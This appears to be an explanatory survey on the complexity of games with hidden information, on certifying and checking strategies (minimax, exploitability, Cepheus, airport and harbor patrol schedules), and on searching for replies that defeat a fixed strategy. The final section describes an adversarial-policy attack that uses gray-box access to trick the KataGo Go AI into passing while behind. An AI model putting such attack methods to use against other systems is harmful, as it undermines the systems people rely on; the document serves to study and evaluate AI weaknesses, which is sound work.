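Adding players makes a game harder when teammates have different information and cannot share it, but not when they all see everything, since a team can then act as one player. Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, describe a one-round game that is already NEXPTIME-complete. An opponent writes down two strings of zeros and ones. One teammate sees only the first string and the other sees only the second, and each writes a string in response. The team wins if the four strings together satisfy a formula that everyone knew in advance.

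Each teammate's strategy is a table with an answer for every string they might see. If the strings have 30 digits, each table has more than a billion rows. A single player who saw both strings could work out an answer for each case separately. The teammates can't, because each answer may depend only on what one teammate has seen, so each row in one table has to work with every row in the other.

If play can continue indefinitely, no algorithm can decide every such game, even with only three players and a finite board. The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can always tell whether a program halts. Two teammates have to recite the record of a program's run, from its start to the moment it halts. The opponent chooses which of them continues and can compare what they say. Neither teammate knows how far the other has got, so the opponent can expose a contradiction if they invent a false record.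 The team can therefore force a win only if the program halts.

A game can be undecidable even on a finite board. Positions must eventually repeat, but Demaine and Hearn explain that the players do not know when this happens, so they may have to remember everything they have seen to play well.

Demaine and Heroor knew of no natural game that researchers had proved as hard as either type of team game. They suggested bridge as a likely example with bounded length and Rengo Kriegspiel as a likely example with unbounded length. Rengo Kriegspiel is a team version of Go in which players cannot see their opponents' stones.

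### Hidden information without teammates

None of these types quite fits two-player poker, which has hidden information but no teammates. Reif (1984) studied games in which each player can hide part of the position from the other, in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*. The memory needed to describe a position is limited, but the number of moves is not. Deciding who wins from a given position is complete for doubly exponential time, in which the work can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

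The extra exponential arises because a player must keep track of every position that might be the real one. Ten yes-or-no facts can describe 1,024 positions, and those positions can form about 10³⁰⁸ different sets. Reif also considered "blindfold" games, in which one player cannot change the shared part of the position. These are complete for exponential memory, a class contained in doubly exponential time.

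Reif's result is about forced wins in games that can go on indefinitely. It does not directly apply to poker, where a hand ends after a few bets and a good player wants a high average result.

In *Competition Adds Complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied games with chance and a limited number of steps, played by two teams of equal size with at least two members each. At each step, all players choose actions, a table gives the probabilities of what happens next, and each player makes their own observations. Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked whether one team can choose strategies that give every member a positive expected reward, whatever the other team does.

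This problem is complete for NEXPTIME with an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any NP question in one step. To solve it, a computer could guess an exponentially long strategy for one team and then use the oracle to check whether the other team has a reply that defeats it. If all the players cooperate, the problem is only NEXPTIME-complete, and with a single player it is PSPACE-complete.

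Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, explains why the proof needs at least two players on each team. In the proof, the players claim to know a valid way to tile an enormous grid, and each teammate must name the tile on a different square without knowing which square the other was given. A single player who knew both squares could invent two tiles that fit together without having a valid tiling. Goldsmith and Mundhenk therefore left open how hard the problem is when one or both teams have a single member.

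Allen also changed the question so that a team's strategy has to succeed only when the other team expects to gain too. This excludes opponents who would hurt themselves just to stop the first team from winning. The problem remains complete for the same class, for teams of any size.

### When one side reveals its whole strategy

The results so far concern whether a successful strategy exists. An overseer who has one side's complete strategy can instead ask how well the opponent could do against it. The strategy gives the probability of each of that side's moves, so the opponent can treat them like rolls of a die, and finding the best response becomes a one-player problem.

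In three-card poker, the opponent has six information sets, one for each card after a check and after a bet. With two possible actions at each, there are 2⁶ = 64 complete replies without randomization. An overseer only needs to compare the two actions at each information set, rather than test all 64 replies. With 100 such information sets, there would be about 10³⁰ complete replies but only 100 comparisons.

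Schmid describes how to compute a best response in any game whose tree of possible moves is written out in full. The computer first works forward to find how likely each hidden situation is, given the known strategy. It then works backward from the endings, choosing the action with the highest average payoff at each information set. If there is no hidden information, the backward pass is enough. In both cases, the computation grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The opponent always has a best response that does not randomize, even when the strategy under review does.

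Finding an equilibrium takes more work because neither side's strategy is known in advance. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that finds a strategy with the highest guaranteed average payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. It runs in polynomial time in the size of the game tree if the players never forget what they have seen or done. The algorithm uses linear programming, which finds the best solution when the goal and constraints are linear. The unknowns are the probabilities of the player's sequences of moves, and the constraints ensure that no reply can push the average payoff below the guaranteed level.

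When the game tree is written out, a computer can find a good mixed strategy in polynomial time and check it in linear time. The gap between finding and checking is much larger if the strategy cannot use randomness. In *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) studied pure strategies, in which a player always takes the same action at a given information set. They note that these strategies are easier to predict, interpret and verify, which matters when safety or the law makes random behavior undesirable.

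A simple security problem illustrates this. Every day, a company sends one of six shipments, chosen at random, by one of two roads. The shipments are worth 17, 21, 29, 33, 36 and 44 thousand dollars. A thief who cannot see which shipment is coming waits on one of the roads and steals whatever passes. If the company assigns each shipment to a fixed road and the thief learns the plan, the company does best to assign $90,000 worth of shipments to each road, which it can do by sending those worth 17, 29 and 44 thousand by one road and the rest by the other. The thief then steals $15,000 a day on average.

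Anyone can check this plan with a few additions. Finding an equal split is easy with six shipments, but with 60 there are about 6 × 10¹⁷ possible splits. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. But if the company tosses a coin each day to choose the road, it also loses an average of $15,000 and doesn't need to solve anything. An overseer who insists on a fixed plan can therefore make the planner's job much harder without making the check much easier.

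Li and colleagues use a similar number puzzle to prove that finding the best pure strategy can be NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) even when the opponent has only two possible strategies. Checking a proposed strategy against both opponent strategies takes linear time.

### When only the rules are written down

The tree for a real game is usually far too large to write out, although its rules may fit on a page. Li and colleagues compared games described by their full tree with games described by their rules, for two-sided games with chance and a bounded number of moves. They asked whether one side has a pure strategy that guarantees a given average payoff.

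| Type of game | Tree written out | Only the rules given |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, perfect information | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Two players, hidden information | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Opponents are a team with separate information | Complete for NP with an NP oracle | Complete for NEXPTIME with an NP oracle |

The classes are larger when only the rules are given because the tree can be exponentially larger than the rules. Two-player poker is closest to the middle row, but poker players can randomize. If they do, a computer can write out the tree and use linear programming, which takes time exponential in the length of the rules.

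A complete strategy, like a completed Sudoku grid, can be easier to check than to find, although a single move is about as hard to judge as to choose, at least in a game like chess. If a short computer program specifies the strategy, the program becomes part of the environment, and the opponent faces a one-player game with hidden information. Such a game is in PSPACE if its length is bounded, whereas finding a pure strategy is NEXPTIME-complete. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is the smaller class, although its hardest problems may still take exponential time.

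This advantage shrinks when the opponents are a team whose members have separate information. Even when the game tree is written out and the strategy is fully known, finding the team's best response is NP-hard if the game includes chance. Li and colleagues describe a proof that can be restated as a game about switches. Each condition on a list can be satisfied in any of three ways, such as "switch 1 on, switch 4 off or switch 7 on". Chance picks a condition. One teammate sees it and names one of its three switches. The other hears only the switch's number and says "on" or "off". The team wins if the answer satisfies the condition.

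The teammates can be sure of winning only if a single setting of all the switches satisfies every condition on the list. Finding such a setting is one of the best-known NP-complete problems. An overseer who wants to know how badly a coalition could defeat a plan may face the same difficulty, even if the overseer can see the whole plan.

### Easy positions and large trees

Complexity classes describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with the size of the board, so they are a poor guide to the difficulty of any particular position. Checkers is EXPTIME-complete when generalized to boards of any size, yet researchers have solved the ordinary 8-by-8 game. Generalized chess is in the same class, but even a beginner can confirm a checkmate in one move on an ordinary board.

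In Hex, an even stronger example, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to connect their own two sides, and the game cannot end in a draw. Deciding who should win from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, but the first player should always win from an empty board of any size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players can't win, so the first player must be the one with a winning strategy, but the proof doesn't show what it is. A judge can therefore know who should win from the starting position without being able to judge any of the opening moves.

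A problem in a low complexity class can still be too large to solve in practice. Computing a best response takes only linear time once the game tree is written out, but two-player limit Texas hold'em has 9 × 10¹⁷ positions, and one pass through them at a billion positions per second would take more than 28 years.

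## Checking a whole strategy against every possible reply

An overseer who has a player's complete strategy can calculate how badly it would do against the most damaging reply. That result alone doesn't show whether the strategy is good, because every other strategy might have an even worse one. In a two-player zero-sum game, the overseer can prove that no strategy has a better worst case by finding a strategy for the opponent that holds the player to that same result, whatever the player does.

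### One guard and two sites

A guard can protect either a power station or a warehouse each day, and an attacker who cannot see where the guard is will attack one of them. An attack on the guarded site fails and costs the defender nothing. An attack on the unguarded site costs $2 million at the power station and $1 million at the warehouse. The attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the average loss, in millions of dollars, for four ways of placing the guard.

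| Guard's strategy | Attack on power station | Attack on warehouse | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the power station | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always at the warehouse | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half the time at each | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| At the power station 2/3 of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the last row, the guard is away from the power station a third of the time, so an attack there causes an average loss of 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. The guard is away from the warehouse two-thirds of the time, so an attack there causes an average loss of 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. An attacker who switches between the sites causes the same average loss, so the overseer doesn't need to predict where the attacker will strike.

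Knowing the strategy doesn't help the attacker. Someone who watched the sites for a year would learn how often the guard is at each one, but attacking either would still cause an average loss of 2/3. Only each day's choice has to stay secret. An attacker who saw the roster every morning would always strike the unguarded site, for an average loss of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. It would then be better to always leave the guard at the power station.

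To see whether any other patrol could improve on 2/3, suppose the attacker chooses the power station a third of the time and the warehouse two-thirds of the time. If the guard is at the power station, the average loss is 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. If the guard is at the warehouse, it is 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. Every patrol loses 2/3 on average against this attacker, so no patrol can guarantee a smaller average loss.

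The guard's strategy and the attacker's strategy together form a certificate that the patrol is optimal. An overseer can check it with these four short sums, without trusting the planner or knowing how it found the strategies. The overseer also doesn't need to believe that a real attacker would behave this way, because the attacker's strategy is used only to show that no patrol can do better.

### The minimax theorem

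If the guard cannot randomize and the attacker knows where the guard will be, the smallest possible loss is 1. If the guard instead knows where the attacker will strike, the loss is 0. Knowing the other side's choice is therefore worth a great deal when both sides use fixed plans. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this advantage disappears once both sides can use mixed strategies and only the probabilities are known. His minimax theorem applies to every finite zero-sum game with two players:

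max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the first player's mixed strategy, *y* is the opponent's, and *u* is the first player's average payoff. The left side is the most the first player can guarantee when the opponent knows *x* and chooses the best reply. The right side is the lowest average payoff the opponent can hold the first player to. By the theorem, these amounts are equal. This shared amount is called the value of the game, and for the guard it is −2/3.

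The theorem covers games with hidden information, such as poker. It also means that a certificate like the one for the patrol always exists, although it may be enormous. Koller and Megiddo used linear programming to find optimal strategies. This method produces the strategies for both sides, so a planner who solves the game that way gets the certificate with almost no extra computation.

Schmid explains that a player who follows optimal strategies in both seats of a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average against any opponent. A game can have several optimal strategies, as three-card poker does for the first player, but they all give the same guarantee. An overseer can therefore approve a strategy that looks different from the one they would have chosen.

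### Measuring how far a strategy falls short

Exploitability, which Brown and Sandholm used to compare methods of subgame solving, is the gap between the best possible guarantee and the strategy's own:

exploitability of *x* = *v* − min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

where *v* is the value of the game to the player using *x*. Always guarding the power station has an exploitability of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and so does splitting the guard's time evenly. In three-card poker, the player who always bets the king but never bluffs with the jack has an exploitability of 1/18 of a chip per hand. For the player who always bluffs, it is 4/18.

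An overseer who doesn't know the value of the game can still put an upper limit on exploitability. Suppose a planner wants the guard at the power station 60 percent of the time. The highest average loss is then 0.8, when the attacker chooses the power station. The planner also submits an attacker who picks a target by tossing a coin. Against that attacker, a guard posted at the power station loses 0.5 on average and one posted at the warehouse loses 1, so every patrol loses at least 0.5. The planned patrol is therefore at most 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 worse than the best one. Its true exploitability is about 0.13, and a better choice of attacker would have lowered the limit to that.

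Exploitability is a poor measure of general skill because it depends only on the result against the most damaging reply. Schmid points out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. An overseer may reasonably prefer the strong program, especially if opponents are unlikely to find the winning line.

### A poker strategy checked in full

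A simple pass through two-player limit Texas hold'em would take years, even at a billion positions per second. In 2011, researchers found a much faster way to calculate a best response, using regularities in the payoffs and the fact that players cannot tell many positions apart. They could then measure exactly how exploitable programs that play the full game are.

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced a strategy so close to optimal that they considered the game essentially solved. No one had done this before for an imperfect-information game that people play competitively. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or about 1.4 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries.

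The program Cepheus learned by playing against itself. At each decision point, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more it would have won by taking each action, and it chose actions in proportion to their regret. In earlier versions of this method, the total for an action that had done badly could fall so far below zero that the program took many rounds to try it again. Cepheus never let a total fall below zero, so it returned to an action as soon as the action proved useful.

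The computation ran on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. It took 68.5 days and 1,579 rounds, for a total of 900 core-years. Storing the numbers in the ordinary way would have taken 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 11.

The finished strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, averaged over the two seats. Against any opponent, Cepheus wins an average of at least 87.7 thousandths per hand as the dealer and loses an average of at most 89.7 when the opponent is the dealer. The value of the game to the dealer therefore lies between these numbers, just as the two strategies in the patrol example fix the value at 2/3.

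To explain why they called this a solution, the researchers imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Even if this person always made the best reply to Cepheus, they would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind through bad luck. The strategy's remaining flaw is therefore too small for a lifetime of play to reveal reliably, but the researchers could calculate its size directly to three decimal places.

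In an extended version of the paper, Bowling and colleagues (2017) compared Cepheus with earlier programs. The table gives their exploitability and their average losses to Cepheus, both in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
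| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |

Polaris narrowly won a match against professional players in 2008, but a perfectly chosen reply would have beaten it by about ten times as much as Cepheus did. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than its predecessor had, but was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved a simplified game in separate pieces, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee for the whole. An overseer with only the match results would have seen steady progress.

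### Certificates for games nobody can search

Limit hold'em is much smaller than the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. When an exact best response cannot be computed, researchers can search for damaging replies, but the most damaging one they find gives only a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability.

An overseer can sometimes get a guarantee without examining the whole game. Suppose the guard in the patrol example could also protect an office, and nobody has worked out what an attack there would cost, only that it would be at most $500,000. The original patrol is still optimal even though it never covers the office, because an attack there would cost less than the two-thirds of a million dollars that the attacker can expect elsewhere. The overseer can confirm this knowing only the upper limit on the damage at the office.

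In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) turned this idea into a general method. Their certificate contains part of the game tree and a strategy for each player. Where the tree is cut short, the certificate gives lower and upper limits on the payoffs beyond that point. Checking the certificate means assuming that unexplored moves will turn out as well as possible for a player who departs from the proposed strategy. If no player can gain more than a small amount even then, the strategies are close to an equilibrium of the full game. The work of checking grows in proportion to the size of the certificate, however large the rest of the game is.

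In games of perfect information without chance, a certificate can be far smaller than the full tree, as with the forced win in ten moves. But some games with hidden information have no small certificate, even for an approximate solution. Zhang and Sandholm's example is a series of rounds in which each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. After each round, only one player learns what the other chose. As rounds are added, a certificate for an approximate equilibrium has to grow almost as fast as the whole tree.

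Their experiments were more encouraging, and they often found very small certificates in large and even infinite games. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, extended the approach to war games and financial simulations that a computer can run but whose rules nobody has written out. These certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty. They apply only to the simulator, so an overseer still has to decide how well it represents the real situation.

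### Random patrols at an airport and in harbors

In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a calculation like the one in the patrol example. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the program, ARMOR, which chooses where police set up vehicle checkpoints and which terminals dog teams patrol. The US Coast Guard has used a similar program, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in Boston since April 2011.

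Both programs use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after learning it. The defender chooses the probabilities of different patrols, and the attacker watches the patrols long enough to learn those probabilities before choosing a target. In a zero-sum game, the defender's best commitment is a minimax strategy.

ARMOR's model is not zero-sum, because an attacker might value the publicity from a failed attack. It also includes several types of attacker, with different aims and abilities, and an estimated probability for each. This makes the model more realistic, but it also makes the defender's result depend on what the attacker wants.

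Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *From physical security to cybersecurity*, give an example with two targets that shows how much this can matter.

| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Attacker's payoff if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the defender has one guard, who covers A 49 percent of the time and B 51 percent. The attacker expects 0.02 from attacking A and −0.02 from attacking B, so it attacks A, and the defender averages 4.9. But if a successful attack on B is worth 1.1 to the attacker instead of 1, the attacker expects about 0.03 from B and attacks it instead, and the defender averages −4.9. An overseer could check all the arithmetic in the original plan and miss this, because the error is in the estimate of how much the attacker values B. Always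 guarding B would prevent any loss whatever the attacker wants, but the defender would give up the chance of averaging 4.9.

Police officers can also weaken a schedule by changing it. Pita and colleagues describe a case with three possible checkpoints, of which the police can use two at a time. ARMOR might choose A and B 70 percent of the time and each of the other pairs 15 percent. If an officer forbids checkpoint C, the program has to choose A and B every time, so the schedule becomes completely predictable. ARMOR allows such changes because officers may have information that it lacks, and it warns them about some potentially harmful ones. An overseer who approved the original probabilities still needs to know how often officers override them.

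### Evidence that the schedules worked

Attacks on airports and harbors are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that a schedule works. A good schedule may also deter attackers, and nobody can count the attacks it prevented this way. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, considered switching ARMOR on and off on different days, but judged this impractical at best and unethical at worst. They had to combine several kinds of indirect evidence, most of it from people who had built the program or were using it.

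The easiest test was to compare schedules within the model. There, three dog teams with an ARMOR schedule did better than six teams that chose terminals at random with equal probability. On one Friday, the expected payoff was 1.37 for the three teams and −1.47 for the six. But the comparison scored both schedules with the payoffs that ARMOR had used to compute its own, so it shows how valuable the method is if those payoffs are right but doesn't test whether they are.

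Taylor and colleagues therefore tried making the assumed losses from successful attacks four times as large. The checkpoint schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. They also warned that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the schedule, so this test covers only one kind of error.

They then paid volunteers to play a game about stealing gold from pirates, whose rules represented an attack on an airport terminal. ARMOR's schedules did better than choosing among the options with equal probability in every version of the experiment, including those where the volunteers couldn't observe the defense. This is better evidence about human behavior than a calculation that assumes perfect reasoning, although paid volunteers may behave quite differently from terrorists.

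The police records are harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, including one car with 16 handguns and several rifles, and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues called this encouraging but not conclusive, and gave no figure for a similar month before ARMOR. A larger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints instead of one, which could have increased finds under any schedule. Before ARMOR, the police had left each checkpoint in place all day and rotated through the locations in a fixed order. Replacing that routine was probably an improvement, but much simpler random schedules would have removed the same pattern.

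In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) examined records of actual patrols as part of their evaluation. Boston's earlier schedules had a regular low point on one day of the week and a peak on another. Both disappeared under the new system, and boats visited the more valuable targets more consistently. The U.S. Coast Guard also reported that PROTECT had eliminated the earlier patterns. An overseer can use these records to verify that crews carried out a less predictable plan, without waiting for an attack.

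A Coast Guard team playing the attackers judged that the patrols had become a stronger deterrent. Crews also began reporting illicit activity in the port, though no such reports were documented before PROTECT. But the same team had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the schedule.

Users sometimes mistook random choice for a fault. One noticed that PROTECT had scheduled no patrols to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test. When a program randomly chooses one of 24 starting hours for each of 60 patrols, about two hours go unused on average. Another user asked why boats kept returning to the same area. They did so because it was far more valuable than the areas they seldom visited. Correcting either apparent fault by hand would have made the schedule worse or more predictable.

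The approach later spread to federal air marshals, ferry escorts and patrols against poachers. Sinha and colleagues report that researchers developed methods less sensitive to errors in the model and used some of them in later systems. In wildlife protection, researchers also began to learn attackers' behavior from data, which is more practical where attacks are frequent. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, rank the deployed systems among the most successful real-world uses of game theory. The systems' adoption shows that security agencies found them useful, but not how many attacks they prevented.

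### Replies missing from the model

The guarantee in the patrol example covers an attack on the power station or the warehouse, but not on both. If two attackers can strike both sites on the same day, the random patrol loses 1 when the guard is at the power station and 2 when the guard is at the warehouse, for an average of 4/3. Always guarding the power station would limit the loss to 1. Adding one attack to the list therefore changes the best strategy from a random patrol to a fixed one, even though all four sums in the original certificate were correct.

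Errors in the payoffs have similar effects. If an attack on the warehouse really causes a loss of 2 instead of 1, the original patrol loses 4/3 there, while dividing the guard's time evenly would limit the loss to 1 at either site. For PROTECT, a risk analysis company estimated the payoffs from harms such as economic damage and loss of life. An overseer can check the calculation with a computer, but has to judge those estimates and the list of possible attacks in some other way.

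### More players and shared interests

The minimax theorem no longer holds when there are more than two players or when the players share some interests. Suppose a city agency and a state agency have one guard each, and both want to protect a power station and a warehouse. In one equilibrium, the city's guard takes the power station and the state's guard takes the warehouse. In another, they swap sites. If each agency follows a different equilibrium, both guards end up at the same site. An overseer who approved each plan because it belonged to an equilibrium would then have approved two plans that together leave one site unguarded.

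A player can still get a guarantee by treating everyone else as a single opponent trying to do it as much harm as possible. But this ignores any chance to cooperate, and in bargaining it may guarantee no more than a party could get by walking away.

### Weak opponents

An optimal strategy may also fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. If an attacker always chooses the warehouse, the optimal patrol still loses 2/3 on average, while a guard who noticed the pattern could move there and lose nothing. How much an optimal strategy gives up this way varies between games. Cepheus does not adapt to its opponents, but it won an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand against visitors to a public website. Among those who played at least 500 hands, it won 225 from the weakest fifth and 87 from the strongest fifth. A professional typically hopes to win about 50 from a weaker player.

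PROTECT's designers gave up the full guarantee to do better against attackers who make mistakes. They used a model called quantal response, in which an attacker is more likely to choose a target with a higher expected payoff but doesn't always choose the best one. If *U* is a target's expected payoff to the attacker, the probability of an attack there is proportional to *e* to the power of *λU*. When *λ* is 0, every target is equally likely to be attacked, and as *λ* increases, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best one. An and colleagues used a *λ* of 1.5 after Coast Guard experts helped them set a plausible range of 0.5 to 4.

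With the same *λ* in the patrol example, the best plan is to guard the power station about 74 percent of the time. If the model is right, this lowers the average loss from 0.667 to 0.648, but if the attacker is fully rational and goes to the warehouse every time, the loss rises to 0.74. An overseer who approves the change accepts a larger possible loss for a small expected gain, and needs evidence about how attackers actually behave.

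In simulations based on Boston's harbor, PROTECT's strategy did better than the minimax strategy over most of the plausible range of *λ*. Its advantage grew when the simulated crews did not patrol exactly as planned. The minimax strategy makes several targets equally attractive, so a rational attacker can exploit a lapse at any one of them. But the simulated attackers all followed the quantal response model, so the simulations could not test whether real attackers do.

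## Searching for a reply that defeats a strategy

When a game is too large for anyone to compute a best response, an overseer can still hold the strategy fixed and have a hired expert or a specially trained program try to beat it. This opponent does not need to play well against any other strategy.

### How the search works

Finding the best response to a fixed strategy is a one-player problem, so, as Schmid points out, any method for solving such problems can be used to approximate it. A common choice is reinforcement learning, in which the searcher plays many games against the strategy and gradually shifts toward whatever wins more.

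The searcher must at least be able to play against the strategy many times. It does better if it can also ask what the strategy would do in situations of its own choosing, because it can then plan ahead using the player's real replies. Researchers call this gray-box access when the searcher can query a program but cannot read its internal numbers. An overseer can often get this access to an AI system by running a copy, but a human negotiator cannot repeat the same negotiation ten thousand times without learning from it.

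The overseer also has to decide what counts as success. In most games this is a high average payoff, but it can be any easily recognized failure by the strategy. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes opponents that play only legal chess moves and try to make an AI model reply with an illegal one. One looks for the move after which the model gives some illegal reply the highest probability. Another moves at random, providing a baseline for judging how much the search adds.

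In a game with hidden information, the searcher may know the strategy but must not see the hidden cards. Suppose an opponent in three-card poker could see the first player's card. When holding a queen, this opponent would call every bet made with a jack and fold to every bet made with a king. Against the equilibrium strategy that bluffs one time in three, the opponent would win 4/18 of a chip per hand, but no reply made without seeing the card wins more than 1/18. A search that used the hidden card would therefore wrongly report a serious flaw in the equilibrium strategy.

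The searcher in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) avoids this mistake. Before each move, it uses the known strategy and the play so far to calculate the probability of each hand the player could hold. It then plans against hands sampled from those probabilities instead of the hand the player actually holds.

### What success and failure prove

In a game that is fair to both sides, a reply that wins on average proves that the strategy is exploitable by at least the reply's average winnings. The overseer can check this by watching the reply play and counting the results, without understanding the reply or trusting whoever found it. This may take a few dozen games of Go, or tens of thousands of hands of poker, where luck matters much more.

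If a search finds no reply that defeats a strategy, one may still exist. The best response does at least as well as any reply the search finds, so the search gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and the true figure may be far higher. In three-card poker, for example, a searcher who tried only the equilibrium strategy as a reply would find no flaw in a player who always bluffs.

A very strong opponent can be poor at finding the reply that defeats a strategy. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly perfect program against one that was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random. In a small poker game, the nearly perfect program won only 30 percent of what a best response could have won. In a dice game, it won 87 percent.

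Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, developed a compromise for players who want to exploit a weak opponent without becoming very exploitable themselves. A searcher working for an overseer can ignore its own exploitability, since it will only play against the strategy being judged.

Timbers and colleagues also tried their searcher on a chess program at different stages of its training. The searcher learned to beat an early version but not later ones. Winning replies certainly existed, because even the finished program could not beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, above level 5 of its adjustable strength. The researchers suspected that their searcher had never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from.

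### Poker programs that did well in tournaments

The best no-limit poker programs of the mid-2010s relied on a simplified version of the game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. They calculated a near-equilibrium strategy for this version, and when an opponent bet some other amount, they treated it as one of the allowed sizes. The leading programs finished very close together in tournaments, but nobody knew how far any of them was from an equilibrium of the full game.

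Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested poker bots with a simple searcher called local best response. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the opponent could hold and updates these after every action, using the opponent's known strategy. It then estimates the value of each possible action as if nobody would bet again, and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

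Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the searcher expects to win 40 percent of showdowns. Checking is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. Suppose also that the opponent would fold half of its hands to a bet of 10 chips, and that the searcher would beat the other half 30 percent of the time. The bet is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips, so the searcher bets.

The table gives the searcher's average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the two columns for the last two rounds, the searcher only checked or called in earlier rounds.

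| Program | Two bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Program that did not group hands | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, losing an average of only 12 and 17 against the opponents used to rank them. Against a worst-case opponent, however, each would have lost at least four times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand.

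The searcher often won much less when it could bet in every round. An exact best response can't do worse with more options, because it can ignore them, so the searcher's lower winnings reflect its own limitations. It was greedy, and bet heavily before it had seen enough cards or drove the opponent out while the pot was still small.

The last row shows that a search can fail even when a winning reply exists. That program used full information about the cards but considered only a few bet sizes. When the searcher kept to the same sizes, it lost 536 per hand, although an exact best response with those sizes would have won 90. When the searcher tried other sizes, it won 2,403. An overseer who ran only the first test would have seen the program win easily.

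Lower bounds also cannot rank programs reliably. The searcher won less from Act1 than from Slumbot, which had beaten Act1 head to head, but a better searcher might have reversed the order.

An overseer can learn what a searcher tends to miss by testing it on strategies with known flaws. In a simplified no-limit game, Timbers and colleagues compared their learned searcher with local best response. Against a player who always calls, local best response found 99 percent of the true exploitability and the learned searcher found 69 percent. Against a player who acts at random, local best response found 65 percent and the learned searcher found 99 percent. Each result is a lower bound on exploitability, so an overseer with several searchers can keep the highest figure.

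Learning a reply also takes much longer than calculating one. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds for a search, while an exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second. The search is worthwhile only when the exact calculation is impossible.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

A search of this kind exposed the weakness in Go programs that Leike mentioned. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself.

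Wang and colleagues had gray-box access to a fixed copy of KataGo. They trained a new program, the attacker, on games against this copy. When the attacker planned ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with no knowledge of Go and would have lost every game to the full-strength KataGo, so they began with early versions from KataGo's training and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker started to win. It therefore had some early success to learn from, unlike the chess searcher.

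The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar trick against their own Go program, and noted that human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given the program the win. When an attack succeeds, an overseer still has to decide whether the test used the rules that matter.

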